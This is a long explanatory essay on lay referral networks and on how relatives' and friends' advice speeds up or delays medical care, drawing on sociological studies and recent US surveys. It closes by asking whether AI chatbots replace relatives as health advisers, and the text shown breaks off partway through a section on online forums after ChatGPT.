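# AI Chatbots and the Advice of Family and Friends in Health Decisions

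## How people seek advice about illness before seeing a doctor

Before seeing a doctor, most people who feel ill wait, treat themselves, or talk the symptom over with someone at home. Some also ask friends, neighbours or a person who has had the same trouble. The relatives, friends and acquaintances whom a person consults about illness make up what sociologists call the lay referral network. These advisers have no professional role, but they may send the person on to others or to a doctor. Asking one of them for advice is called a lay consultation. Many people now ask AI chatbots the same questions, and the effect depends on what their human advisers were already doing.

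In an invented but ordinary case, a man in his fifties notices a tightness across his chest at ten at night. He blames his dinner, swallows an antacid and decides to wait half an hour. At half past ten his wife sees him rubbing his breastbone. She thinks he looks grey and wants him to ring someone, but he says it is nothing. She telephones a friend who had a heart attack two years earlier. The friend tells them that his own attack felt like a tight belt, hardly a pain at all, and that he too had blamed his dinner. The man still does not want to make a fuss, so his wife calls a late-opening pharmacy to ask whether the antacid should have worked by now. The pharmacist asks about his breathing, his arm and whether he is sweating, and tells them to call an ambulance. By a quarter past eleven a doctor is looking at his ECG.

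By the time a doctor gives an opinion, seventy-five minutes have passed, and the man and three other people have already given theirs. The order is the same whether the trouble is in his heart or his stomach.

### Freidson's lay referral system

*Patients' Views of Medical Practice*, by the sociologist Eliot Freidson (1961), traced how people in the Bronx, New York, sought advice about illness before seeing a doctor. Freidson visited 36 families, interviewed 71 people and sent postal questionnaires to a larger group. All of them belonged to a prepaid insurance plan, so seeing one of the plan's doctors cost them nothing extra. This removed much of the influence of money and made the influence of other people easier to see.

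Freidson divided medical care into six steps. A person decides that he needs help, decides that he needs it from a doctor rather than a priest or a lawyer, finds a doctor, and cooperates with the examination. The doctor diagnoses and prescribes, and the patient carries out the treatment. Only diagnosing and prescribing require medical skill. The other five steps depend on what the patient does, which other people strongly influence.

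One husband in the study had a "cold" that lasted for weeks. His wife insisted it was an allergy, but he refused to bother a doctor with a mere cold. When it came back the next year, she reminded him that his uncle, a physician, also suspected an allergy, and she persuaded him to see a doctor they were friends with. The friend diagnosed a cold and joked about her diagnostic skills. In the third year she sent him to a different doctor, who diagnosed hay fever and brought it under control.

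Freidson concluded from these histories that people usually diagnosed themselves, talked to their household, treated themselves, sometimes consulted friends and relatives, and then saw a doctor. In perhaps most of the episodes people described, they asked nobody outside the home, and no parent of a baby with a fever and signs of pain asked around before calling the doctor. People consulted more widely when the complaint was neither urgent nor obvious and the household could not decide what to do. One woman had a pain in her leg for several months before she began asking relatives, one of whom suggested an orthopaedic hospital. Freidson admitted that these proportions are rough because people easily forget such conversations.

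People also kept giving advice after the patient had seen a doctor. A surgeon told one woman with a cyst on her breast to come back in two weeks so that he could see how it changed before deciding whether to operate. A friend told her that another doctor had cured the same condition with injections, and she went to that doctor immediately.

Freidson had named the lay referral system a year before the book, in a 1960 article called "Client Control and Medical Practice", and returned to it in 1970. The article defined it as the beliefs about illness that lay people hold, which differ from group to group, together with the chain of personal contacts through which a sick person reaches a doctor. The sociologist Howard Becker, in *The Lay Referral System*, quotes the 1970 version, which describes the people met on the way, such as someone who had the same symptoms and got over them, a former nurse,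 and a druggist with a good tonic. The pharmacist in the chest case, like the druggist, has a professional role and so is strictly outside the lay network, but a frightened couple at eleven at night may not make that distinction.

In Freidson's account, how readily a person reaches a doctor depends on two features of their network of lay advisers. The first is how many advisers the person consults between the first symptom and the decision to see a professional, and how closely connected those advisers are. In a truncated network, the person consults nobody beyond the immediate family, or nobody at all. The second is how well the network's beliefs about illness match those of doctors. Combining the two features gives four types of network, each with its own expected use of care.

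| | Extended network | Truncated network |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs far from doctors'** | Strong resistance to medical care. Most people use folk healers. They call a doctor for minor illness, or in desperation. | Beliefs discourage seeing a doctor, but few people reinforce them. The person tries a doctor sooner and in less desperate circumstances. |
| **Beliefs close to doctors'** | Advisers reinforce medical ideas. The person is the least likely of all to turn to a non-medical healer. | The person may treat himself for a long time, then goes straight to a doctor. He uses other healers only when desperate. |

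On this view, a large network strengthens whatever its members already believe. If they distrust doctors, anyone inclined to see one must "run a gauntlet of anti-professional advice", and each further conversation adds to the delay. Each further conversation encourages the visit when members share the doctors' outlook. The man with the tight chest belongs in the lower left of the table because his wife, his friend and the pharmacist all think of heart trouble and hospitals. If the friend had trusted a herbalist, the same telephone call might have kept him at home until morning.

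The evidence in the book, a comparison of poorer and richer patients, bears on part of this scheme. Among 83 lower-class patients, 76% had lived in their neighbourhood for six years or more and 78% had close friends living nearby, compared with 46% and 56% of 71 upper-middle-class patients. The poorer patients' advisers were local and close-knit and knew little about medical services across the city, a system Freidson called parochial. The richer patients, whose system Freidson called cosmopolitan, mostly decided within the household. When they did ask around, their scattered, well-informed friends could point them to many more doctors. Freidson offered reasoning but no counts for the four types themselves, and described the whole study as a tentative construction of concepts and hypotheses. Becker calls the argument elegant but "too good to be true", and notes that Freidson went on to concede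 that real cases show all kinds of mixtures.

Later critics had a different complaint, which *Navigating the Lay Referral System for Treatment‐Seeking Decisions During Illness* (Onuegbu, Harlock and Griffiths, 2024) summarises. They argued that Freidson paid too little attention to the sick person's own choices and to how advisers can use a consultation to control or exclude the person asking. The paper's interviews with 30 adults in two Nigerian slums support the point about choice. The interviewees lived among many neighbours but discussed illness with only a few relatives and friends, because they did not trust the rest.

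### Zola's triggers

Freidson's theory describes the route to the doctor better than it explains why a person sets out on one day and not another. Irving Zola, a sociologist at Brandeis University, took up that question in a 1973 paper, "Pathways to the doctor". Zola started from the observation that people have symptoms much of the time, so that having a symptom, even a severe or frequent one, cannot by itself explain a visit. Something else tips the balance. The general practitioner Alex Burrell (2023), in *Do Zola's triggers need re-evaluating for 21st century primary care?*, lists the five triggers that Zola identified:

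- a crisis between the person and someone else;
- a symptom that the person sees as interfering with social or personal relations;
- sanctioning, which is Zola's term for one person pressing another to seek care;
- a symptom that the person sees as interfering with work or physical activity;
- "temporalizing", for example by setting a deadline and seeking advice if the symptom outlasts it.

The man on the sofa temporalizes when he gives the antacid half an hour to work. His wife sanctions when she tells him to ring someone. Her part is more interesting for the theory because she offers no new medical facts but keeps telling him she is worried.

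Zola studied patients aged 18 to 50 at three outpatient clinics of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston: an eye clinic, an ear, nose and throat clinic and a general medical clinic. The patients were Italian, Irish Catholic or Anglo-Saxon Protestant, and the groups differed in what had brought them in. Sanctioning, or being pressed by someone else to seek care, was "the overwhelming favourite of the Irish". Zola also found that patients were most likely to break off treatment when the doctor had paid no attention to their trigger. Burrell thinks the triggers still match everyday practice but doubts how widely the study's findings apply. It took place in one hospital's specialist clinics, left out older adults, and is half a century old, so it long predates remote consultations. It also included only people who had come to a clinic, so it missed those whom nobody pressed and who stayed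 at home.

### The Network Episode Model

The sociologist Bernice Pescosolido combined these ideas into a more general account, the Network Episode Model, first published in 1991. *Beyond Rational Choice* (Pescosolido, 1992) considers the whole episode of illness, meaning the series of contacts a person makes, in whatever order, from first suspecting that something is wrong to judging whether treatment worked. These contacts include conversations with relatives. Older models treated a visit to the doctor as a single private decision in which a person weighs costs against benefits, and a relative's opinion as at most an influence on that decision. For Pescosolido, asking a relative is already a way of dealing with the illness, and for many complaints it is the only one a person uses.

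In Pescosolido's account, people calculate, but they also act from habit and feeling and do much of their thinking in conversation. In *The Social Symbiome Framework*, Pescosolido (2014) reported on 109 people entering mental health treatment for the first time. Only 45.9% told a story of having chosen to go, while 22.9% described coercion and 31.2% had "muddled through", arriving without much of a decision by anyone. These findings are hard to explain with a model in which individuals choose alone. Mental illness probably involves more coercion than most complaints, so the percentages do not transfer to chest pain, though people with chest pain may well muddle through too.

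The model has four parts: the social context, the person's informal network, the treatment system, and the "illness career", which is the person's path through the episode. *Social networks and secondary health conditions*, a study of people with spinal cord injuries, used this framework. The informal network can be described by its structure, content and function. Structure is how many people the network holds, how close they are, how often they meet and whether they know one another. Content is what those people know and believe, including whether they trust doctors. Function is what they do for the person who is ill, such as listening, advising or lending money. For example, a man may have a large, close network (structure) whose members think that hospitals kill people (content) but would sit up with him all night (function).

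*Social pathways to care* (Green and Pescosolido, 2023) describes the structure of a person's social network as setting how strongly it "pushes" them, and its content as suggesting whether to trust medical care. The study tested this on 400 adults in Indiana who reported a mental health or emotional problem in the past year. Of these, 74% had talked to relatives about it, 67.3% to friends and 49.5% to a doctor, nurse or similar health worker. About 3% had talked to nobody. People with larger networks tended to have used a wider range of helpers, and people whose relatives and friends trusted doctors tended to have reached specialists. These results fit the model, but each person gave only one interview, and the answers do not show whether people talked to relatives before or after seeing a doctor.

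Professionals make up a small part of people's social networks even after treatment has begun. Perry, Pullen and Pescosolido (2016), in *At the intersection of lay and professional social networks*, asked 169 people in their first major contact with mental health services to name the people in their lives, and treatment providers made up 9% of the names.

### What the advisers do

In the chest case, the wife and friend help the man in several ways, some better covered by research than others. They interpret his symptoms. The wife decides that grey skin is a bad sign, and the friend suggests that a vague tightness could be a heart attack. They press him to seek care, which Zola calls sanctioning, and the wife has to try three times. They also give practical help. The wife makes the telephone calls, and she will pack his bag and sit in the waiting room. In Onuegbu and colleagues' interviews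 in Nigeria, and in the studies they review, practical support often means money for the clinic. Emotional support, such as listening and sympathy, comes with the practical help.

Family and friends also pass on experience. The friend knows what a heart attack felt like to one person, which is narrower than what a cardiologist knows but easier to recognise oneself in. People's experiences differ, so asking several of them tends to bring several opinions, as the woman with the cyst discovered. Becker thinks this protects patients, because those with many lay advisers, whose ideas differ from the doctors', find support for doing something other than what the doctor orders. That support can also lead them away from treatment they need. In the Nigerian interviews, lay advice sometimes prompted people to seek care in good time and sometimes was unhelpful.

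The last job of friends and family is to be accountable for their advice. If the friend had said "it's only wind" and the husband had died, the friend would have had to face the widow. The wife has more at stake than anyone except her husband. Writers on lay referral seldom list accountability as a job, perhaps because it comes automatically with being related to someone or expecting to see them soon.

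Onuegbu and colleagues count websites and online forums among the sources people consult before seeing a doctor, and cite a study in which parents asked an online forum about infant care before asking friends and family. Access is uneven. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 95% of respondents in the Nigerian slums had never looked for health advice on the internet.

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) distinguish older chatbots, which match a question to a preprogrammed reply, from newer ones such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which use large language models (systems trained on a great deal of text) to compose a new reply each time. A man whose chest feels tight one evening can type "tight chest after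 dinner, should I worry?" into his phone and get an answer before he mentions it to his wife, making the chatbot his first adviser.

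## When relatives and friends speed up care and when they delay it

In the chest case the wife hurries her husband towards hospital, but many spouses delay care. Alonzo's 1986 study of 1,102 people with chest pain measured how long those around a patient considered the symptoms before calling for medical help. Colleagues and other non-relatives took about 20 minutes, family members about 30 and spouses about 35. Alonzo thought patients found it harder to argue with non-relatives or talk them out of calling. The husband in the chest case has probably had years of practice at reassuring his wife about his symptoms.

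Whether people lose something by asking a chatbot first depends on how well relatives and friends advise them. That advice speeds up care in some cases and delays it in others.

### Small, close-knit networks and late arrival after a stroke

Dhand, Luke and colleagues (2019), in *Social networks and risk of delayed hospital arrival after acute stroke*, set out to explain Alonzo's result. They cite estimates that about 80% of strokes happen in front of someone else, and that carers or witnesses make about 96% of the emergency calls. Patients therefore rarely decide alone whether to call.

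The researchers surveyed 175 patients in St Louis and Boston, usually at the bedside within five days of a first stroke. All the strokes were ischaemic, meaning a blocked vessel had cut off blood to part of the brain, and 88% were mild. Of the patients, 108 had reached hospital within six hours and 67 had taken longer. Half of the early group and none of the late group received a clot-dissolving drug, which doctors give only in the first four and a half hours.

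Patients named the people they had discussed important matters with, socialised with or sought support from in the previous three months, and said which of them knew one another. The researchers used these lists to calculate the size of each network and its "constraint", a measure devised by the sociologist Ronald Burt. Constraint is high when a network is small, its members know one another and the ties between them are strong. A woman whose only contacts are her husband, her sister and two grown-up children has high constraint, but it would be lower if she also had colleagues and fellow choir members who had never met her family.

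Late arrivers typically named five people and early arrivers eight. Median constraint was 61 for the late group and 40 for the early one. After adjustment for age, stroke severity, ambulance use, living alone, education, race and income, each extra person in the network was associated with 17% lower odds of arriving late (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.92). Each extra point of constraint was associated with 4% higher odds (1.04, 1.02 to 1.06), which compounds to more than double the odds over the 21 points between the two medians. The two effects overlap because a small network raises constraint by definition, so they cannot be added together.

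The share of relatives in the network hardly differed, at 62.5% for late arrivers and 57.1% for early ones. Dhand and colleagues conclude that relatives are not especially likely to miss a stroke. In their account, a closed network delays care because the same information and opinions keep circulating within it.

They also interviewed 27 of the patients. Nine of the 12 late arrivers had first told, or been with, someone emotionally close, compared with seven of the 15 early arrivers. The gap could easily be chance with numbers this small, but the interviews show how a delay builds up. Late arrivers held back some of their symptoms, argued about what to do, and then found that the others agreed with waiting. After a long argument, one told her husband to hold off because she would see her own doctor the next day. Another had numbness down her left side, and her husband and sister persuaded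 her not to worry because it came and went. Each person in such a conversation can take the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. In another case, coworkers called 911 without discussing it with the patient.

Networks may matter less in a severe stroke, when there is little to discuss about whether to seek care. Except in the 27 interviews, the researchers knew about patients' networks but not who was with them during the stroke. They did not measure whether patients recognised the symptoms, and patients described their networks afterwards, when the journey to hospital may have influenced their answers. The association was not statistically significant among Black patients alone, who were a small group. Dhand and colleagues suggest that doctors identify patients with small, closed networks and help them plan ahead, for instance by agreeing to call a particular friend, but they had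 not tested whether this works.

*Pre-hospital delay and its influencing factors in patients with acute ischemic stroke*, a cross-sectional study, also linked low social support to late hospital arrival, independently of other factors. A person with nobody to call may reach hospital as late as someone whose confidants all advise waiting until morning.

### Close families and psychiatric care

Much earlier research on mental illness had also suggested that close ties might delay care. In "Social networks and pathways to psychiatric treatment" (1977), the sociologist Allan Horwitz reported that patients with strong family ties and closed circles of friends tended to reach treatment later than patients with weaker family ties and more open circles. "Social relationships and psychiatric help-seeking," based on a survey of 3,481 adults in Baltimore, found married people less likely than others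 to seek psychiatric treatment. A spouse may delay treatment, or may supply some of the support that people otherwise look for in treatment, and the survey comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

Carpentier and White (2002), in *Cohesion of the Primary Social Network and Sustained Service Use*, linked close networks of family and friends to sustained contact with services before a first psychiatric admission. They studied 80 outpatients of a Montreal psychiatric hospital, all young adults with schizophrenia or a major mood disorder. They used medical files and interviews with the patients and 48 relatives to reconstruct the period between the first unusual behaviour and the first psychiatric admission, which averaged 2.6 years. Forty-four patients had a cohesive network, meaning that at least three people, including the patient, were all in touch with one another, cooperated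 and meant to stay involved. Only 25 of the 80 patients had voluntarily kept up contact with any service before admission, and the odds of doing so were 3.7 times higher for those with cohesive networks.

Carpentier and White attribute this to conversation within the family. In cohesive families, the people closest to the patient had a time or place to discuss what they were seeing. One couple constantly discussed their child's behaviour but never agreed on when the trouble had begun. The mother dated it from a layoff and bankruptcy, and the father from an earlier suicide attempt, but the discussions convinced them both that something was wrong. Families like this then offered practical help, such as a flat or a job, and used it as leverage to get the person to see a professional. One mother said of her son's first consultation, "He didn't have the choice."

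The Montreal result conflicts less with the stroke study than it first appears to. Stroke patients need treatment within hours, while these families had months or years, so talk that would delay stroke treatment can help a family recognise a slow illness. The Montreal study also counted a network as cohesive only if its members got on with one another, and 18 families with the necessary three-way contact did not. Cohesive networks were larger too, averaging 3.5 members against 2.4. The finding is partly circular, however, because the researchers judged cohesion from the same interviews and files that described the search for help, and families that found treatment may remember having pulled together. Every patient had also ended up in hospital, so the sample leaves out anyone whose family helped them avoid admission.

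People outside the immediate family, who act quickly in a stroke, seem to rarely suggest seeking help for mental illness. In *Pathways to psychiatric care in urban north China*, 80% of patients said they were the first to suggest seeking help, 18.5% credited immediate family, and 1.3% credited other relatives, friends or colleagues.

### Advice where doctors are scarce

In the crowded, poorly served settlements of many fast-growing cities, a lay adviser may be the only one within reach. For *Systematic review of lay consultation in symptoms and illness experiences*, Onuegbu, Larweh and colleagues (2021) searched six databases for research on such places and found 13 studies, from India, Kenya, Bangladesh, Nicaragua and the Philippines. They identified two good effects of lay consultation and two bad ones, each based on one or two studies.

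Family and friends can speed up care by sending people to formal services. In 2010, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 64 people in a slum in Bankura, West Bengal, who had "chest symptoms", meaning a cough lasting three weeks or more, which is a warning sign of tuberculosis. About 44% had gone to a formal health facility on the advice of family or friends. The reviewers rated the survey's quality three out of five because they could not tell whether the sample was representative or whether people who declined to answer had skewed the result. The review also has no matching figure for people whose relatives talked them out of going, so the 44% does not show the net effect of advice. Recommendations can also build trust in providers. In an Indian study, patients who were generally wary of formal services chose and stayed with providers whom relatives and neighbours had vouched for.

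The harmful effects are more serious. Researchers in Delhi interviewed the parents of infants who had died and found that relatives' advice had encouraged some parents to go against a doctor's instruction to take the child to hospital. The study gives too little detail about that advice to show why parents followed it. In the Philippines, neighbours correctly noticed tuberculosis symptoms, but their intrusive remarks shamed some people into hiding the illness and avoiding a diagnosis.

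For *Use, characteristics and influence of lay consultation networks on treatment-seeking decisions*, Onuegbu, Harlock and Griffiths (2023) surveyed 480 adults in two slums in Ibadan, Nigeria, about their latest illness or health worry. Of these, 400 had talked to at least one lay adviser, usually one or two relatives. In 86% of these conversations, the person only mentioned the problem and wanted nothing in particular, yet 680 of the 683 advisers gave some kind of help.

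Most people who sought treatment went to informal providers, especially patent medicine vendors, who sell drugs without professional registration. The odds of using formal care were about a quarter as high for people who had consulted only non-relatives as for those who had consulted only relatives (odds ratio 0.23, 0.08 to 0.67). Based on the American stroke study, one would expect roughly the opposite. Outsiders can pass on only what they know, and in these slums that may well be the name of a good medicine seller. Relatives more often gave practical help, which may explain part of the gap, since clinics cost money and only 18 of the 480 people had health insurance. People whose advisers were spread across the household, the neighbourhood and further away had about twice the odds of using formal care (2.04, 1.02 to 4.09), though this result is barely statistically significant. The paper's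 abstract reports this last finding in the wrong direction.

Onuegbu and colleagues' follow-up interviews with 30 adults show how varied the advice was. A woman who had lost her sense of taste and smell rang her husband on his night shift, and when he got home he told her to go to the hospital. Another woman told a neighbour she felt weak, took the tramadol (a strong painkiller) that the neighbour recommended, fainted and ended up in hospital. About a third of the interviewees thought the advice was useful because they felt better after following it, although many minor complaints improve anyway. Some checked advice by asking several people or a medicine vendor. Few checked with a doctor, because that usually cost money.

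Only three of the 30 people had used the internet to decide what to do about a health concern. One had already bought medicine from a chemist when he searched his symptoms on Google. The results suggested typhoid, and he decided he needed a hospital. Neighbours could notice an illness without being told. When one man stayed at home during the day, they knocked on his door to ask whether he was well.

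The same people can also change their advice over time. *Navigating uncertainty*, a study of tuberculosis in Blantyre, Malawi, found that relatives and neighbours endorsed home remedies and self-medication while symptoms were mild. Once the person was visibly ill, siblings, employers and teachers urged them to go to hospital, and some gave them the fare or went with them. Because tuberculosis is infectious, it is late to seek care only once neighbours can see the illness.

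### What relatives know about family history

A mother or sister knows which illnesses have run in the family, information that a friend, a colleague or a chatbot has only if somebody supplies it. Low, Whitaker and colleagues (2015), in *Women's interpretation of and responses to potential gynaecological cancer symptoms*, interviewed 26 London women who had recently had symptoms such as bloating, pelvic pain or unusual bleeding. The interviewers did not mention cancer, so the women described the symptoms as they had understood them at the time.

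Several women had compared symptoms with relatives, which usually reassured them. A woman of 50 with frequent urination asked her mother and sister whether they had it too, because she thought such things ran in families. If they did, she reasoned, "they're still alive, why should I not be?" This reasoning is flawed because she could ask only relatives who had survived. A woman of 60 did not worry about wind because her mother and aunt had also had it. A third woman had pain on her left side every other month. Her grandmother told her that the women of the family released two eggs at a time, and that this was why the family had so many twins.

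Family history could also send a woman to the doctor. A 64-year-old woman had read that persistent bloating like hers could mean cancer, and she knew of "quite a history of cancer" in her family. She was frightened and sought care. Family history led some women to seek care and others to delay it, depending on whether the relatives they had in mind had been ill or well.

Low and colleagues point out that most such symptoms are harmless, so women who decided that theirs were normal were mostly right. The study did not follow the women to a diagnosis, so it is not known which of them were wrong. All 26 were white, and 16 had a degree. The evidence on the value of relatives' knowledge is therefore a set of stories from one city, which show that women use this knowledge but not how often it leads them to the right decision.

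### Which features of a network predict good advice

Network size is the feature most consistently linked to getting care. Larger networks were associated with earlier arrival after a stroke in the United States and with sustained treatment in Montreal. Green and Pescosolido found that people in Indiana with larger networks turned to a wider range of helpers. All three results come from North America, and size does not help much if everyone in the network has the same reason to avoid services. *Help-seeking for mental health and substance use problems*, a network study of people in contact with the criminal justice system, describes "entangled" networks, which were larger than others and included many friends with similar problems. A higher proportion of their members were unsupportive of seeking help. One man in such a network said nothing because he feared looking like an idiot, though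 another was encouraged by seeing his friends get help.

Close ties seem to delay care in an emergency but help in a long illness, provided that people get on. This is the most plausible reading of the stroke and Montreal studies together, but neither followed the same kind of network through both kinds of illness. Good quantitative evidence from two American hospitals supports the claim that close-knit networks delay emergency care for mild stroke.

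Freidson expected advisers' beliefs about medicine to matter a great deal. The Indiana study supports this, since people whose relatives and friends trusted doctors were more likely to have reached specialists. In the Ibadan survey, however, people whose advisers all favoured modern medicine were no more likely than others to use formal care (odds ratio 1.01, 0.62 to 1.66). Advisers' trust in modern medicine may make little difference where few people can afford a clinic.

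Medical knowledge among relatives is the feature with the least evidence, although a relative who has it should be the best adviser. Neither the stroke study nor the Ibadan survey reports whether a person's circle included a nurse or a doctor. Green and Pescosolido cite studies in which migrants reached mental health care sooner after turning to compatriots who had been through something similar, but those compatriots had experience of illness, not medical training. One single mother in Montreal, a nurse on a psychiatric ward, mentioned her child's behaviour once to the ward psychiatrist but had nobody to talk it over with regularly. When the child was discharged after a first admission, her former husband told her that it had been "just a small crisis because of drugs".

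## Whether chatbots replace relatives or join the conversation

Suppose the man with the tight chest had asked a chatbot about it at ten o'clock, before his wife noticed anything. If the answer had reassured him and he had kept quiet, the chatbot would have replaced a conversation with her. If he had told her about the tightness anyway, the chatbot would have been an addition. Or she might have seen him rubbing his breastbone and heard him say that it was probably reflux, because he had just looked it up. She would then be judging the chatbot's answer as her husband relayed it. This is mediation, and it also happens in reverse when he tells the chatbot what his wife thinks and asks whether she is right.

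Replacement, addition and mediation each need different evidence. To show replacement, researchers would have to find that people who take up chatbots talk to relatives less than they otherwise would have. They could follow similar users and non-users over time, or ask users whether they would otherwise have consulted someone. If chatbot use grew while people talked to relatives as much as before, that would suggest addition. Counting conversations cannot reveal mediation, because relatives still talk and only the content changes. Researchers would need to know what people told each other and where they had learned it. All three effects can also occur in one evening, if a man skips a call to his friend, still talks to his wife and quotes the chatbot to her.

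### How many people ask a chatbot, and in what order

The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,494 American adults online on 15–17 July 2026 and asked where they had first turned for health information in the last three months. Search engines came first for 24%, healthcare professionals for 22%, and health websites such as WebMD for 12%. Friends or family came first for 12%, AI tools such as ChatGPT for 8%, social media for 5% and online forums for 2%. AI tools came first for 11% of Millennials and 5% of baby boomers and older people.

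Few other surveys put relatives and chatbots in the same list. Gallup did so in a web survey on 20–26 November 2025, but let people name every source they use. It found that 33% seek medical information from friends or relatives who are medical professionals, 20% from friends or relatives who are not, and 16% from AI. Some people presumably chose both kinds of friend or relative, so between 33% and 53% ask at least one kind, which is at least twice the share who ask AI. The 33% is striking because research on lay networks has hardly looked at medical knowledge within the family. A nurse is a borderline member of her brother's lay referral network, because she is a health professional but not his.

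For *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 adults on 20–26 October 2025 about seven sources. Of these adults, 85% get health information at least sometimes from healthcare providers, 66% from people with a similar health issue and 22% from AI chatbots. Most (73%) use three or more of the seven sources, so a new source is unlikely to simply replace an old one. However, "people with a similar health issue" includes strangers who post videos about their condition, as well as friends who share it, and leaves out relatives who don't.

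Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports its next survey, of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. In it, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The 22% found eight months earlier counted only people who use chatbots "at least sometimes", a higher bar than "ever", so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth.

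The health policy organisation KFF has the better measure of growth because it asked the same question in 2024 and 2026. KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults on 7–31 May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information and advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports an earlier poll of 1,343 adults, conducted from 24 February to 2 March, in which 32% had used a chatbot for this purpose in the past year. In that poll, 29% of all adults had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health.

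Chatbots have become a common source of health advice in the United States within about two years, though only a minority of people use them this way. None of these organisations has comparable data on whether people talked to relatives less over the same period.

### Why the surveys mostly measure the loss of doctors

Pollsters have asked much more about whether chatbot users skip the doctor than about whether they skip relatives. In KFF's February–March poll, 42% of those who asked a chatbot about physical health and 58% of those who asked about mental health did not follow up with a doctor or other health professional. These figures don't by themselves show that chatbots replaced doctors. Most everyday complaints never reach a doctor, with or without a chatbot, so many of these people would not have seen one anyway.

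*Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a survey by Gallup and the non-profit West Health, came closer to measuring replacement. Of 5,660 adults questioned between 27 October and 22 December 2025, 25% had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 59% said one reason was that they prefer to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% that they prefer to do it afterwards. Also, 14% said that, because of what the AI had told them, they had not seen a provider they otherwise would have seen. A test of replacement requires this comparison between what people did and what they would have done. West Health projects the 14% to about 14 million adults, but 14% of its own estimate of 66 million users would be about 9 million.

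An equally short question could ask chatbot users whether there was a friend or family member they would otherwise have talked to but did not. West Health's release reports no such figure. Of the 12 reasons for using AI that it lists, six mention a doctor or provider and none mentions a relative. The nearest is being "too embarrassed to talk to a person", which 18% of recent users chose and which could refer to a doctor or a relative. The questionnaire in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) offers chatbot users the options of deciding whether to go to a doctor and learning more about a doctor's diagnosis, but nothing about deciding whether to tell a spouse or checking what a spouse said.

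This emphasis probably has several causes. The sponsors work on healthcare and worry about missed appointments. Visits also leave records, while conversations at home leave none and, as Freidson admitted of his own interviews, people soon forget them. The phrase "health information" also excludes much of what relatives do. A man who tells his wife that his chest feels tight would be unlikely to say he had sought health information from her. Green and Pescosolido's Indiana study asked people whom they had talked to about a problem, and a far larger share named relatives than in the YouGov and Gallup surveys. The wording probably accounts for part of the difference, although the Indiana study covered only people with mental health or emotional problems.

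Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* reports a survey by the digital health firm Rock Health that asked what users did after a chatbot query. Of those users, 42% searched for more information, 40% consulted a provider and 35% discussed it with family or friends. This is direct evidence that some people talk to family or friends as well as a chatbot. The other 65% did not necessarily replace their relatives with a chatbot, since some had presumably talked to them first and others had minor questions they would not have raised with family anyway.

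### What relatives could have lost

The YouGov figures put limits on how far chatbots can have replaced friends and family as first advisers. Of every 100 adults, 12 now ask friends or family first and 8 ask a chatbot first. If all 8 used to search the web first, chatbots have not replaced friends and family as first advisers for any of them. If all 8 used to ask friends or family first, the number who do so has fallen from 20 to 12, a drop of 40%.

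| How many of the 8 used to ask friends or family first | Friends' and family's earlier share | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 in 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 14 in 100 | 14% |
| 4 | 16 in 100 | 25% |
| All 8 | 20 in 100 | 40% |

If chatbots drew from every other source in proportion to its current size, only about one of the 8 would have come from friends and family, and the loss would be about 9%. The true figure may well be lower, because asking a chatbot is more like searching the web than asking a friend or relative.

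Older surveys also suggest that most people had stopped going to relatives first for information long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which left little room for chatbots to replace relatives as the first source. *The Role of Family as a Source of Health Information* cites figures showing that the share of American adults who turned first to the internet for their most recent health search rose from 61.2% in 2008 to 74.4% in 2017. A 2019 survey in Germany, cited in *Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information*, found that one in three people turned first to the internet, and that family and friends ranked behind both professionals and online sources.

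People can regularly get health information from family and friends, however, even if they almost never go to them first. *Social Media as a Platform for Cancer Care Decision-Making Among Women* surveyed 607 women online. Among 551 who had ever looked for health information, four in five had gone to the internet first the most recent time, 2% to family and 0.5% to a friend or coworker. Yet 34.5% of the women who answered another question had used family and friends as a source of health news or information in the past month. Because the survey was conducted online, it will overstate the internet's lead.

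A count of first advisers can also miss a real loss. Suppose the man tells his wife about his chest, as before, but they then ask a chatbot instead of phoning the friend who knew what a heart attack felt like. A pollster would still record the wife as first adviser, although the chatbot had replaced the friend. Chatbots may be most likely to replace people at this point, because Freidson's families went outside the household mainly when they could not decide what to do, and a couple in that position can now ask a chatbot. In Freidson's terms, their network would become more truncated. The stroke study linked smaller networks to delay, but did not examine what happens when a chatbot takes the place of a friend.

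Comparing heavy and light users of AI does not settle whether chatbots replace people. Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, surveyed 1,090 people in China in July and August 2025 and grouped them by the kinds of support they got from conversational AI. The group that relied on it most for comfort and companionship scored lowest on support from people in real life, at 1.76, and the group that got the least support of any kind from AI scored highest, at 3.58. Confiding in AI may reduce human support, or a lack of human support may lead people to confide in AI, and a single survey cannot show which. The survey also covered support in general, not health advice.

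### Online forums before and after ChatGPT

The closest thing to causal evidence comes from online forums, where people publicly ask strangers for help. Forums store every question with its date, so researchers can compare how many were asked before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Forum members are not relatives, but they play part of the same role when they share their own experiences.

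The first evidence that chatbots replace human advice came from programmers. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were its Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, in countries where ChatGPT is officially unavailable. The other two covered advanced mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then did badly. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release, and activity dropped 25% relative to the comparison sites. Beginners and experts cut their posting by similar amounts.

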